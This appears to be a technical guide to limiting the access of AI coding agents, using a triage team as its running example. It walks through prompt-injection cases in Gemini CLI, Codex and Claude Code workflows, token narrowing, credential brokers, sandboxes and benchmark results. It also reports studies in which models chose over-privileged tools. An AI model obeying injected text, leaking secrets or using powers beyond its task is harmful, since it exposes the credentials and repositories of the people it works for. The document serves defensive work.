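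In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that Anthropic's fixes were not lazy and that each one closed the specific hole. But he argues that paying a bounty for each bypass encourages a vendor to treat the problem as solved when the underlying exposure remains. The fixes reduced what the attacker could do from running any program to leaking a secret one character at a time, which is still fast enough to steal an API key.

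Other researchers were finding related problems in the same action. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub.

#### Gemini CLI

Google's repository used Gemini CLI to triage new issues. According to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, the security company Aikido had previously reported a prompt injection flaw there, and Google patched it within four days.

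Meged used the security configuration that Google recommends for workflows that handle untrusted input. The configuration included a list of permitted commands, but Gemini CLI ignored the list when it ran in a mode that approves every tool call, according to the advisory text published by Mondoo. The agent could then read credentials from the parent process, as in the JAW case. An attacker might have used the stolen GitHub token to alter Gemini CLI itself and reach the organisations that install it.

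OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates Google's advisory to 24 April and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it as CVE-2026-12537. Google tightened the handling of permitted commands and stopped Gemini CLI from automatically loading settings from whatever folder an automated workflow gave it. The folder must now be explicitly marked as trusted.

Some existing workflows will run without their folder settings until someone adds that statement. A team that adds it for every folder, including those containing changes proposed by strangers, brings back much of the risk. Enforcing the command list doesn't solve the whole problem either. In the JAW case, the agent stole a credential using only listed commands.

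#### Codex

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read the issue and classified it. An ordinary program checked the classification, and the second run, which held a GitHub token, acted on it.

Codex reads standing instructions from AGENTS.md at the start of every run. A hostile issue could lead the first run to write to that file, and the second run would then follow the attacker's instructions as if they were the team's own. The check between the runs didn't prevent this because it examined only the classification, not the files left in the folder. Mynavi News attributes the flaw to a mistake in the rules for which files Codex treats as read-only.

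A team that assessed each run separately could have considered both safe, because the run that read the stranger's text didn't hold the token. Only the two runs together met the three conditions. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Underhill reports Novee's warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable, and they would have to separate the stages themselves.

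The triage team's paths should include any file that one run can write and a later run will read. On the team's runner, the agent's settings file in the user profile is one example. A cache shared with a release job would be another, as in Cline's case. If a later job needs a result from triage, that job can start with a fresh copy of the project and accept only a label from a fixed list.

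## Narrowing the access

The triage runner still needs its other three credentials after the publishing key is removed. The team has to decide the minimum access each one must grant for the runner to do its work.

### Five limits on a credential

Administrators often describe a token as "read" or "write", which covers only one of the limits they could set:

- The operation. Labelling an issue and changing code are both writes, so "write" alone is too coarse for the triage agent.
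- The resource, such as one repository instead of every repository that an account can open.
- The intended recipient, which the standards call the audience. If a token names the issue tracker as its audience, a dishonest issue tracker can't use it at the company's file store.
- The duration.
- The sender, meaning the workload (the particular running program) that may present the token.

Teams often overlook the sender because most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A sender-bound token works only with the workload's private key. The two published methods are mutual TLS, in which the workload proves it has the key when it opens a connection, and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which it signs a proof for each request. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce either proof.

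Binding a token to its sender helps against theft, but not against an attacker who steers the agent, because the agent is still the rightful sender. It also does little against an attacker whose code runs on the agent's machine and can use the private key there.

### From a user's grant to a token for one service

OAuth Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another. Suppose a company runs an authorisation server, which checks identities and issues tokens, and an employee asks an assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository.

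1. The employee signs in and agrees that the assistant may act for them. The server gives the harness a token for the task. OpenAI recommends tying this task token to both the agent's runtime and the person who started the task.
2. When the agent asks to read the issues, the harness sends the task token back to the server with a token that proves the agent's own identity. It names the service it wants to contact and the operations it needs.
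3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. A field in the task token called "may_act" can name the permitted agent.
4. The server issues a new token that has the issue tracker as its audience, permits only reading in that repository and expires within minutes. A field called "act" records that the agent is acting for the employee.
5. The harness presents the new token to the issue tracker, which checks the issuer, audience, expiry and permitted operations before it returns anything.

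The narrowing happens in the fourth step and depends on how the company has configured its server. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that token exchange can record a chain of people and agents without reducing the authority of anyone in it. A server could follow the standard and still return a token as broad as the first one. A team can test its server by requesting more access than the task needs and seeing whether the server refuses.

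The task token needs protection too. If code in the agent's shell can read it, an attacker may be able to exchange it for any access the server's policy allows.

### What MCP requires and what is still a draft

MCP's current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and dated 28 July, make authorisation optional. If a server supports it over the web, the client, which is the part of the harness that talks to the server, must name that server when it requests a token. The server must reject tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass them on to another service. Binding a token to its audience in this way works only when the authorisation server supports it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

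These rules don't apply to an MCP server that the harness starts on the same machine and communicates with directly. Under the specification, such a server should take its credentials from the environment, so the ambient authority described earlier remains.

The specification only recommends least privilege. A client should request the scopes that the server names when it first refuses access. If the server names none, the client should request every scope on the server's list of supported scopes. That list is meant to be minimal, but if a developer includes every scope, clients that follow this rule will request them all.

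| Measure | Published standard | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the token's recipient | Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) | Required where the server supports authorisation over the web |
| Request only the operations needed | OAuth lets clients ask for limited scopes | Recommended |
| Exchange a token for a narrower one | Token Exchange (RFC 8693), which permits narrowing but doesn't ensure it | Not among the standards it builds on |
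| Bind a token to its sender | Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) and DPoP (RFC 9449) | Not among the standards it builds on |
| Reduce authority each time one agent delegates to another | No common standard | Not covered |

A product can therefore comply with MCP and still use bearer tokens, which a thief can present to the intended server until they expire.

Some of the other documents that vendors cite are unfinished. MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft. OpenAI's guide also refers to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which it labels an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. A buyer who reads that a product "supports" this draft should ask which version and which measures it implements.

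### Counting repository-hours

A rough measure of a token's exposure is the number of repositories it can open multiplied by the hours it remains valid. A 90-day token for 12 repositories gives 90 × 24 × 12 = 25,920 repository-hours of access, compared with one repository-hour for a one-hour token limited to a single repository. Parkinson and colleagues note that an application registered with GitHub can obtain one-hour tokens limited to named repositories and permissions.

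The figure measures exposure, not the probability of an attack, so it does not mean the smaller token is 25,920 times safer. An attacker who has that token at the right moment can copy a repository in seconds. The sum also leaves out the type of operation, so an hour of read access counts the same as an hour of delete access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, but accept that such values are arbitrary.

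Renewal also increases the total. A job that fetches a new one-hour token every hour for 90 days accumulates 2,160 repository-hours, although each stolen token soon becomes useless. Such a short lifetime would have mattered in Cline's case, where the publishing token remained valid after the reported exposure.

### Three jobs for the triage team

The triage workflow has one job that reads text from strangers, writes to the repository and, until the clean-up, could publish the library. The team now splits this work across three jobs, each on a fresh runner.

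| Job | What starts it | Does a model read outside text? | Credentials and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A new issue | Yes | The model API key, and a token that can only read the public repository |
| Commenting | The end of the reading job | No, an ordinary program does the work | A token that can write to issues in that repository but can't change code |
| Publishing | A maintainer, when a release is ready | No | A token that can upload this one package |

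The reading job produces a draft reply and a label from a fixed list. The search server can use the same read-only token, so the team revokes the old key that gave access to private repositories.

GitHub's permission for writing to issues also allows closing and editing them, which the commenting job doesn't need. The team therefore restricts the program to adding a label and posting a comment. The program takes the issue's number from the event that started the workflow and ignores any number in the model's output, so a hostile issue can't direct a comment to another issue.

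OpenAI recommends workload identity federation for publishing where a service supports it. The automation platform confirms the release job's identity, and the registry gives that job a short-lived token, so the team doesn't have to store a permanent key. If the registry doesn't support this, only the release job should have the key, and that job shouldn't share a cache with triage.

A stranger can still influence the label and the reply. This misuse stays within the permitted scope, so it needs a separate check. The split also leaves the model API key in the job that handles hostile text. Code running in that job could copy the key into the draft reply, which the commenting job would then post.

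### When one agent delegates to another

In larger workflows, a coordinating agent may divide a task among sub-agents, which may divide it again. If each receives the coordinator's full token, an attacker who compromises even the least important sub-agent gains all of the coordinator's access. Each agent should therefore delegate only part of its own authority.

Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, turns this into a calculation that the infrastructure performs without asking any agent. A scope S has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to a sub-agent whose role has scope S₂, the sub-agent receives

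(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both the coordinator's scope and its own role permit, and it inherits every prohibition from either. Suppose the coordinator may read repositories A and B, and the sub-agent's role allows reading and commenting in B and C. The sub-agent can then read B and do nothing else.

The design also sets budgets for things such as irreversible actions and the number of delegations. A sub-agent inherits the record of what its parent has already used, so creating more sub-agents doesn't restore the budget. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's reachable blast radius can't exceed its parent's. It can be just as large, however, if the role definitions are too permissive.

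Narrowing an agent's access can still leave it with permissions that are harmful in combination. An agent that may read confidential documents and send email, for example, can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The design therefore records which types of action have already occurred in a session and refuses one that would complete a forbidden combination. It also checks the agent's identity, whether the action belongs to the current task instance and fits the purpose declared at the start, whether a high-impact action has any approval it needs, and whether the audit log is available.

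Muruaga tested these checks on three public collections of attacks, assuming each time that the model had already obeyed the attacker.

| Test | Attack success without the checks | Attack success with them |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 data thefts | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, 510 directly harmful actions | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
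| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation of records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In the first two collections, the test only measured whether the policy would refuse the attacker's tool call, so the 100% figures follow from the set-up. The AgentDojo test ran 609 task-attack pairs, inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call.

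The 0% results depend on the policy containing the right prohibitions. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the InjecAgent policy, successful data thefts rose from 0% to 39.9%. Most of the harmful actions that got through in the second row were single actions within the agent's scope, which a rule about combinations can't catch. An attack split across two sessions also succeeded, because each session starts with an empty history.

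Only a small part of this evidence concerns delegation. Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. This supports the claim that the software implements the calculation correctly. The benchmark figures mostly show the value of checking combinations and declared purposes, and none comes from a system in everyday use.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes an authorisation broker that issues a new token at each delegation. Each token grants narrower access than the last, expires soon and works only for the workload that receives it. The broker checks every tool call against the token without using a model.

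A system built for comparison passed one broad bearer token unchanged to every agent and let the model decide what to do with it. Four kinds of attack succeeded against this system: misusing an agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and exploiting a compromised sub-agent. The broker stopped all four. The comparison system had no defences by design, so its failures were predictable.

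Their review of existing software is more informative about current practice. They ran an attack scenario in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The first three, all popular frameworks for building agents, leave authorisation to the developer. MCP restricts which server may accept a token but doesn't reduce the authority passed between agents.

Neither paper tested a live OAuth deployment. Taken together, their readings of the standards identify three things that an ordinary deployment doesn't enforce unless somebody adds them:

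- A token need not become narrower when one agent delegates to another.
- A bearer token works at its intended service for whoever holds it.
- The service judges each request separately, so it won't notice a harmful combination of permitted requests.

These are design gaps, whereas the flaws Zhou and colleagues found in live servers were errors in implementing OAuth, which a better design wouldn't necessarily prevent.

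Dantuluri and Sundi also ran 2,000 random delegation scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the broad token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. That average is just the size of the tasks they assigned, so bigger tasks would raise it. The more useful result is that, with the broker, adding tools to the environment doesn't increase what the sub-agent can reach.

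The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, as expected with any sound digital signature. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to avoid using the broker. In another test, however, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code or tested it with a live model.

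### When nobody can list the access in advance

Narrowing access is easier for a triage agent than for an assistant that does whatever its user asks. The coding assistant in Parkinson and colleagues' example summarises issues in one task, repairs a failing build in the next, and then needs a different repository. A token with only the permissions needed for the first task would not let it complete the second.

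Narrowing access sometimes prevents agents from completing legitimate work, and Muruaga's results suggest how often. Across 949 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and attacks, the full set of checks reduced the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points. The reduction was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving the actions that the checks allowed with approval. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without simulated approval.

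#### Granting everything in advance

A broad grant avoids these interruptions, but it relies on the agent to use no more authority than each task requires. As mentioned earlier, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

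The over-privileged rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool errors accounted for much of the over-privileged use. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. The 30% figure therefore describes how models behave when tools fail, and would probably be lower where tools work reliably.

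In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models. Five larger models ranked in the same order as in the original study, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9% instead of 55.9%, so individual scores should be read with caution. They also found that the original measure misses many uses of powerful tools. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on it but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios, usually after trying each ordinary tool once, although a second attempt with any of those tools would have worked.

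Parkinson and colleagues then labelled each tool with its level of privilege and told the models to prefer the lowest. For Qwen3.5-397B, the over-privileged rate fell from 38.4% to 2.9%, and the share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Labels and instructions take little effort and are worth adding, but even with both, this model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Newer models may do better. A team that doesn't want an agent to use an administrative tool should still leave that tool out of the session, particularly since the agent may treat a refusal under a narrow token as one more error to work around.

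#### Letting the agent ask for more

An agent can start with little access and request more when it needs it. MCP supports this through step-up authorisation. When a token doesn't cover an operation, the server names the missing scope and the client requests a new token.

When the client asks for a new scope, it should also ask for its old ones. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that dropped its earlier scopes and got stuck in a loop of requests. Because the token keeps its old scopes, its authority grows during the task and doesn't shrink by itself, so a team that wants an extension to be temporary has to discard the wider token once the operation is done. WorkOS, an identity vendor, also warns that step-up authorization concerns only the token's scopes and doesn't check that a person is present.

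If the user has to decide on each access request, the prompts soon become routine. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Their alternative, elastic least privilege, grants temporary access automatically within a limit the owner sets in advance. In their example, access lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each grant uses up part of a budget, and repeated requests use more of it. The agent is never allowed certain combinations, such as access to untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out.

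In their simulation, an agent repairing a build first borrowed read access to find the fault and then held write access for six minutes. When a hostile issue steered the agent into collecting private code, it obtained eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but it couldn't publish anything because that would have required the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the idea, so the results aren't evidence that it works in practice. The guarantees hold only if every credential passes through the system that issues the loans, so one forgotten key in the environment would defeat them.

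#### Fixed task profiles

A task profile is a set of permissions that the team writes once for each kind of work. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent has to repair faulty code that a company keeps in a private repository. It can read the code and run any tests the company has approved. It can also propose its repair as a draft pull request, but it can't merge it. If the repository contains an instruction to disable a security test, the agent can still propose that change but can't put it into production.

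Profiles need no decisions during the task, so they are the best choice for unattended work such as triage, but somebody has to foresee the kinds of work and keep the profiles up to date. A developer's assistant could start each task with the nearest profile and request any other permissions for a few minutes, with a person deciding on requests outside the owner's limit. The owner can then use the record of these temporary permissions to maintain the profiles. If most tasks of one kind need the same extra permission, the owner can consider adding it to the profile, after checking that it is safe to hold permanently. The owner can also remove permissions that the agent never uses.

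## Isolating credentials and confining code

The triage team has to keep the model API key in the job that reads strangers' text, but it can move the key where the agent and its commands can't read it. It can also confine those commands so that hostile code can reach little else.

### How a broker makes a call

A credential broker lets an agent use a secret without holding it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a prototype for web requests and remote logins. A web request goes through it in six steps:

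1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be the agent.
2. The agent asks for permission to perform one kind of operation. It gives the secret's name, but not its value, and the web address and type of request it needs.
3. The broker compares this with its policy. It can refuse, ask for further approval or issue a handle, which is a reference that works only in this session and for a limited time and number of calls.
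4. The agent sends the handle with the content of its request. The broker checks that the handle is still valid and that the message isn't a copy of an earlier one. It then checks the destination, size and format, and rejects any login details that the agent has added.
5. The broker adds the secret and makes the call.
6. The broker removes credentials from the response, returns the rest to the agent and records the operation in a log.

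The rule about added login details stops hostile code from sending data to an approved provider under the attacker's own account, where the attacker could read it.

Responses need filtering because harnesses usually put a tool's output into the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found to debug logging. A developer prints a key while testing, and the harness later shows the printed text to the model. A broker can filter only the responses that pass through it, so a tool that holds its own key can still leak it through debug output.

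For remote logins, the prototype itself checks the other machine's identity against a recorded key and then runs the command there. A broker could instead give the agent a connection that signs login requests, as many developers' tools do, but Jin and colleagues thought it would be too hard to limit how such a connection is used. Workflows that depend on one would have to change.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same separation in a commercial service. Anthropic first ran the harness, the credentials and the model's code in one container, so an attacker could get the credentials just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. The service now keeps tokens for MCP tools in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when it calls the tools. Anthropic didn't want to rely on narrower tokens alone, because that means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and models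 keep improving.

Git access works differently in that service. The set-up process uses a repository's token to download the code, then configures the local Git connection with the token so the agent can push changes without handling the token itself. The post doesn't say where the token is stored. In an ordinary Git set-up, a token in a connection's address is stored in a file that any code in the project folder can read, so a team that copies this pattern should check whether its token is exposed this way.

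### A test of one vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) reports tests, run on 27 September 2026, of Corvic Security Vault, a credential broker made by the researchers' own company. Code in the company's sandbox names a connector, such as GitHub, and the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox. The researchers ran two experiments, each with one connector, and recorded the expected result of every probe beforehand.

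| What the code in the sandbox tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Search its 20 environment variables and the file that lists them | No secret |
| Look in 12 common locations for credential files, and for mounted secrets | Nothing there |
| Inspect its own prepared request to GitHub | No credential attached |
| Send the request to GitHub | GitHub accepted it as authenticated |
| Call three services that repeat back whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
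| Call OpenAI's API, which the connector didn't cover | Rejected for lack of a credential |
| Ask two cloud providers' internal addresses for a machine credential | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, and none found a leak. The successful call to GitHub matters because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other probes. The second connector, for a US economic-data service, stayed secure but didn't work, because the service took its key from the web address and the vault had put it in a header.

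The experiment had no comparison group, such as a rival broker or an agent that held its own key, so it can't show how much leakage the vault prevents. It also didn't measure delay or cost, or test redirects, login token renewal, MCP sessions or a destination that an attacker had taken over. It is a useful check that the product does what its makers intended, but independent testers with a hostile agent might find problems it missed.

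Jin and colleagues compared three systems by prompting agents to reveal a web API key. The two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, while the broker never did. None of the three leaked a login key. The broker added 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to a remote command, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

They also prompted the agents to use their credentials outside the permitted scope. No attempt succeeded on any system, including the two without a broker, so the test doesn't show whether a broker prevents misuse.

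### What an attacker can still ask the broker to do

An attacker who steers the agent can request any operation that the broker's policy allows. This makes the broker a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker in a container beside each agent, accepts that whoever compromises the agent can use the broker's interface.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale from 1 to 25 before and after adding the vault. The score for a user pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only to 12, and the score for a connector with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but their order makes sense because a vault doesn't narrow a token's scope, and prompt injection targets the agent's choice of action.

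A broker may also fail to distinguish the agent from other code running beside it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on GitHub's automation platform, keeps the model key in a proxy. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that this proxy doesn't check whether a request comes from the agent or from other code in its container. If the agent runs a hostile test suite there, the tests may be able to query the model at the team's expense.

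The attacker still can't take the key to another machine or use it after the job ends, and the broker can limit the number of calls and record each one. A broker aims to prevent the key from being stolen, whereas a short token lifetime only limits how long a stolen token works.

### Files, processes and network

The operating system or a program outside the agent should enforce confinement. Ganesan lists safeguards running inside the agent's own process as a recurring cause of failure, because text that subverts the agent can also subvert them. Yet most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies.

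Coding agents need compilers, libraries and test tools, so an empty container is seldom practical. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a workflow sandbox that gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can use the installed tools but can't alter them or see what is in the covered folders.

According to GitHub's architecture page, in this mode the agent can still write to the home folder, where many harnesses keep their settings. A team should therefore separately make those settings read-only. The Amp case shows the risk of letting an agent edit the list that restricts it. A changed project setting can also take effect somewhere less protected, such as a developer's laptop with no sandbox.

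Secrets also need their own container, because a command could otherwise read them from a parent process, as happened with Gemini CLI. GitHub puts the model key in the proxy's container and the MCP credentials in a gateway's container, and runs the agent in a separate container that has neither. After each task, the team should also end any process the agent left running, because it keeps the access it started with.

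GitHub attaches the agent's container to a private network whose only way out is a proxy with a list of approved domains. This list should start empty. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, of which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of forbidden domains would probably have the same weakness.

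### What a sandbox shares with its host

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and devices for every program. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the kernel they share with the host.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The kernel, which gives each container a separate view of files, processes and network | 89 to 433 milliseconds extra at start-up in one experiment, then under 1 millisecond per operation |
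| Process with kernel filters, such as Linux's Landlock and seccomp | The kernel, but the process can make fewer kinds of request to it | About 1.8 milliseconds to start a process, plus 0.06 milliseconds for the checks |
| Container with its own application kernel, such as gVisor | The host kernel, but the application kernel handles most of a program's requests first | Slower file and network operations, by an amount that depends on the task |
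| Small virtual machine, or microVM | The hardware and the hypervisor (the program that divides it up), but not the kernel | 150 to 450 milliseconds to start, plus memory for a second kernel |

A flaw in the host kernel or the container software can break the isolation between containers. A microVM isolates code more strongly because the code runs on a separate kernel and would also have to get past the hypervisor to escape. Kernel filters add protection to an ordinary container with very little overhead.

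The container figures come from an evaluation of AgentBound, and the figures for filters and microVMs come from a study of compositional exploits, both discussed below. The machines and methods differed, so the figures don't rank the options precisely. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on execution security and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Start-up time is rarely a good reason to choose weaker isolation, since one turn of a language model takes a second or more.

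GitHub's workflows run on a virtual machine called a runner. This keeps a hostile job away from the rest of the platform, but it doesn't separate the agent from a broker on the same runner, because their containers share the runner's kernel. GitHub offers optional microVMs for stronger isolation. A team could also put the broker on another machine, which is worthwhile when the broker holds something more valuable than a model key.

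### Permissions for MCP servers

An MCP server that the harness starts on a laptop normally runs with all the user's permissions. *AgentBound*, by Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), gives each server a list of permissions, much as a phone does with its apps.

The server's developer writes a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. At start-up, the user narrows each capability to particular folders, variables or web addresses. The server then runs in a container that blocks everything else, and its code doesn't have to change. If the agent asks for a permission the manifest doesn't cover, the run stops.

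Few servers have manifests yet, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' maintainers. Seventeen maintainers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and the rest didn't reply. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% counts only the manifests that were accepted or rejected (17 out of 21).

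The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 96.5% of individual capabilities, but this figure overstates how well they match, because most servers need only a few capabilities and it is easy to agree on the ones they don't need. The two manifests matched completely for 28 of the 48 servers. In 23 of the 29 differences, the generated manifest left out a capability, which may stop a server from working but doesn't expose anything. The other six would have granted access that the server didn't need.

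More than 83% of the 296 servers needed network access, and 74% needed to read files. Many therefore needed both, and a server with both can steal a document. The choice at start-up of which folders and addresses a server can access therefore matters more than the manifest.

Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five, and stopped only some of the attacks in the remaining one. For example, it blocked two servers that tried to send data to a new address, but not a tool description that told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment went through a permitted service.

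AgentBound confines only MCP servers, so an agent's own shell needs a separate sandbox. It relies on Docker, a container system, and on the host's kernel. Its network filter looks up the approved domain names once, at start-up, and allows connections to the resulting IP addresses. Since many websites can share one address, the filter may allow connections to sites the user did not approve.

### Harmless tools that share a folder

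Tools that each have few permissions can also be harmful in combination. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), gives an example with two ordinary tools. One checks a project's settings file, which contains credentials, and writes a report to a scratch folder, but has no network access. The other posts a summary file to the team's chat but is not allowed to read the settings file. If the agent runs the first tool and then gives its report to the second, the credentials leave the machine even though neither tool has broken a rule.

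The researchers built attack tasks from 32 such tools. Five scanners that inspect one tool at a time flagged none of them, which is reasonable, since the tools contain nothing malicious. Unprotected agents completed the attacks in 72.9% of 354 trials with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 79.4% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 84.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shah and Kathrotia think the newer models completed more attacks because they are better at planning and recovering from errors, so more capable agents may make this problem worse.

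Many of the tasks were written as routine work orders that told the agent to perform the harmful steps, so these rates don't measure how often an outsider would succeed. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 19 of the 30 tasks that relied on prompt injection (63%). That rate is probably a better guide for a triage agent, though the sample is small.

The CompGuard defence lets only one tool hold permissions at a time. It runs each turn in a new process with its own sandbox, then ends the process and withdraws its permissions. CompGuard stopped every attack that reached a forbidden action, but in two tasks part of the attack took effect first. A few characters reached a local test server, and a settings file was changed, which CompGuard then restored. Agents solved 98 of 100 ordinary tasks with CompGuard and 91 without it, apparently because early refusals kept them from straying from the task.

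This tested short-lived processes but not short-lived workspaces, because the project's files stayed on disk between turns. Ending a process can't prevent the leak in the chat example, since the credentials are still in the scratch folder when the next process starts. CompGuard caught such cases by recording which files contained secret data and refusing to send that data out. It wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary tasks when it treated the whole settings file as secret, and 2% when it tracked individual settings.

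With a simpler defence that only searched commands for suspicious text, an average of 66.9% of the main attacks succeeded, compared with 79.6% with no defence.

The study did not test deleting the workspace after each task. Deletion keeps one task's files from influencing the next, which was the problem with the instruction file that two Codex runs shared. It would not have helped in the chat example, where both tools run during the same task, and it can't undo a change that the agent has already committed to the repository. In one group of tasks, the agent altered a test or build file that caused harm in a later automated build, and 8 of 30 such attacks succeeded without a defence.

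Workspaces are easy enough to replace that they can be discarded routinely. Anthropic's service can rebuild a lost container from a standard recipe because it keeps the session record outside the container. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a system that returns an agent's environment to an earlier state within a few milliseconds. In the chat example, though, the simplest way to protect secrets is to keep credentials out of the settings file, so that the first tool has none to copy.

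### When an approved service carries data out

An allowlist of domains limits where a program can connect but does little to limit what it sends. GitHub's engineers warn that an agent can encode a secret in a public issue or comment, and a workflow that serves a GitHub repository can't practically block GitHub. Even reading can leak data, as Novee showed with Hugging Face's download counts.

The administrator's list may also be incomplete. Pluto Security's *securing claude managed agents* found that Anthropic's service allowed full internet access by default. With the restricted setting, the sandbox could still reach some of Anthropic's own systems that weren't on the customer's list. Pluto Security considers this expected, since the service needs those connections to operate, but a team should test from inside the sandbox which systems are reachable.

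Encryption limits what a network proxy can check. CompGuard's proxy reads the destination's name at the start of an encrypted connection but not the content that follows. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that a content delivery network shared by many websites could hide the real destination.

Approving operations works better than approving domains. A broker can permit reading one repository and refuse every other request to GitHub, including reads of a repository that an attacker controls. GitHub's workflows give the agent a read-only connection and hold its proposed comments and code changes until it has finished. A separate job can then apply them, so the agent never writes directly to a public page. What that job publishes can still contain data from the agent's sandbox, so the sandbox should hold as little confidential material as possible.

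### The triage team's reading job

The open-source team now divides the reading job among several containers on a runner that the platform discards afterwards.

| Container | What it holds | What it can contact |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A fresh copy of the public repository, an empty scratch folder, and read-only settings and plugins | The broker and the issue-search server |
| Broker | The model API key and the read-only repository token | The model provider, and GitHub for reading this repository |
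| Issue search | The search program, with no key of its own | The broker, for searches of this repository only |
| Tests and attachments | A copy of the code, the attached file and libraries installed in advance | Nothing |

The tests and the attachment loader run in a separate container because strangers can influence the code they execute without steering the model. The container has no access to the network or the broker, so that code can't spend the team's money or fetch more software. The agent receives only the test output, which it should treat as untrusted text.

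The broker accepts only the model requests that triage needs and refuses any key the agent supplies. It also limits spending on each issue and, because an attacker can open many issues, total spending each day.

An attacker who takes complete control of the agent's container can still use the model until the limit is reached, occupy the runner until the job times out, and read the team's instructions to the agent. Those instructions might then appear in the draft reply, so the team should write them as if they were public. If a flaw in the kernel or the broker also exposes the two credentials, the attacker can run up charges on the model account until the team revokes the key, but the repository token gives access only to what anyone can already read.

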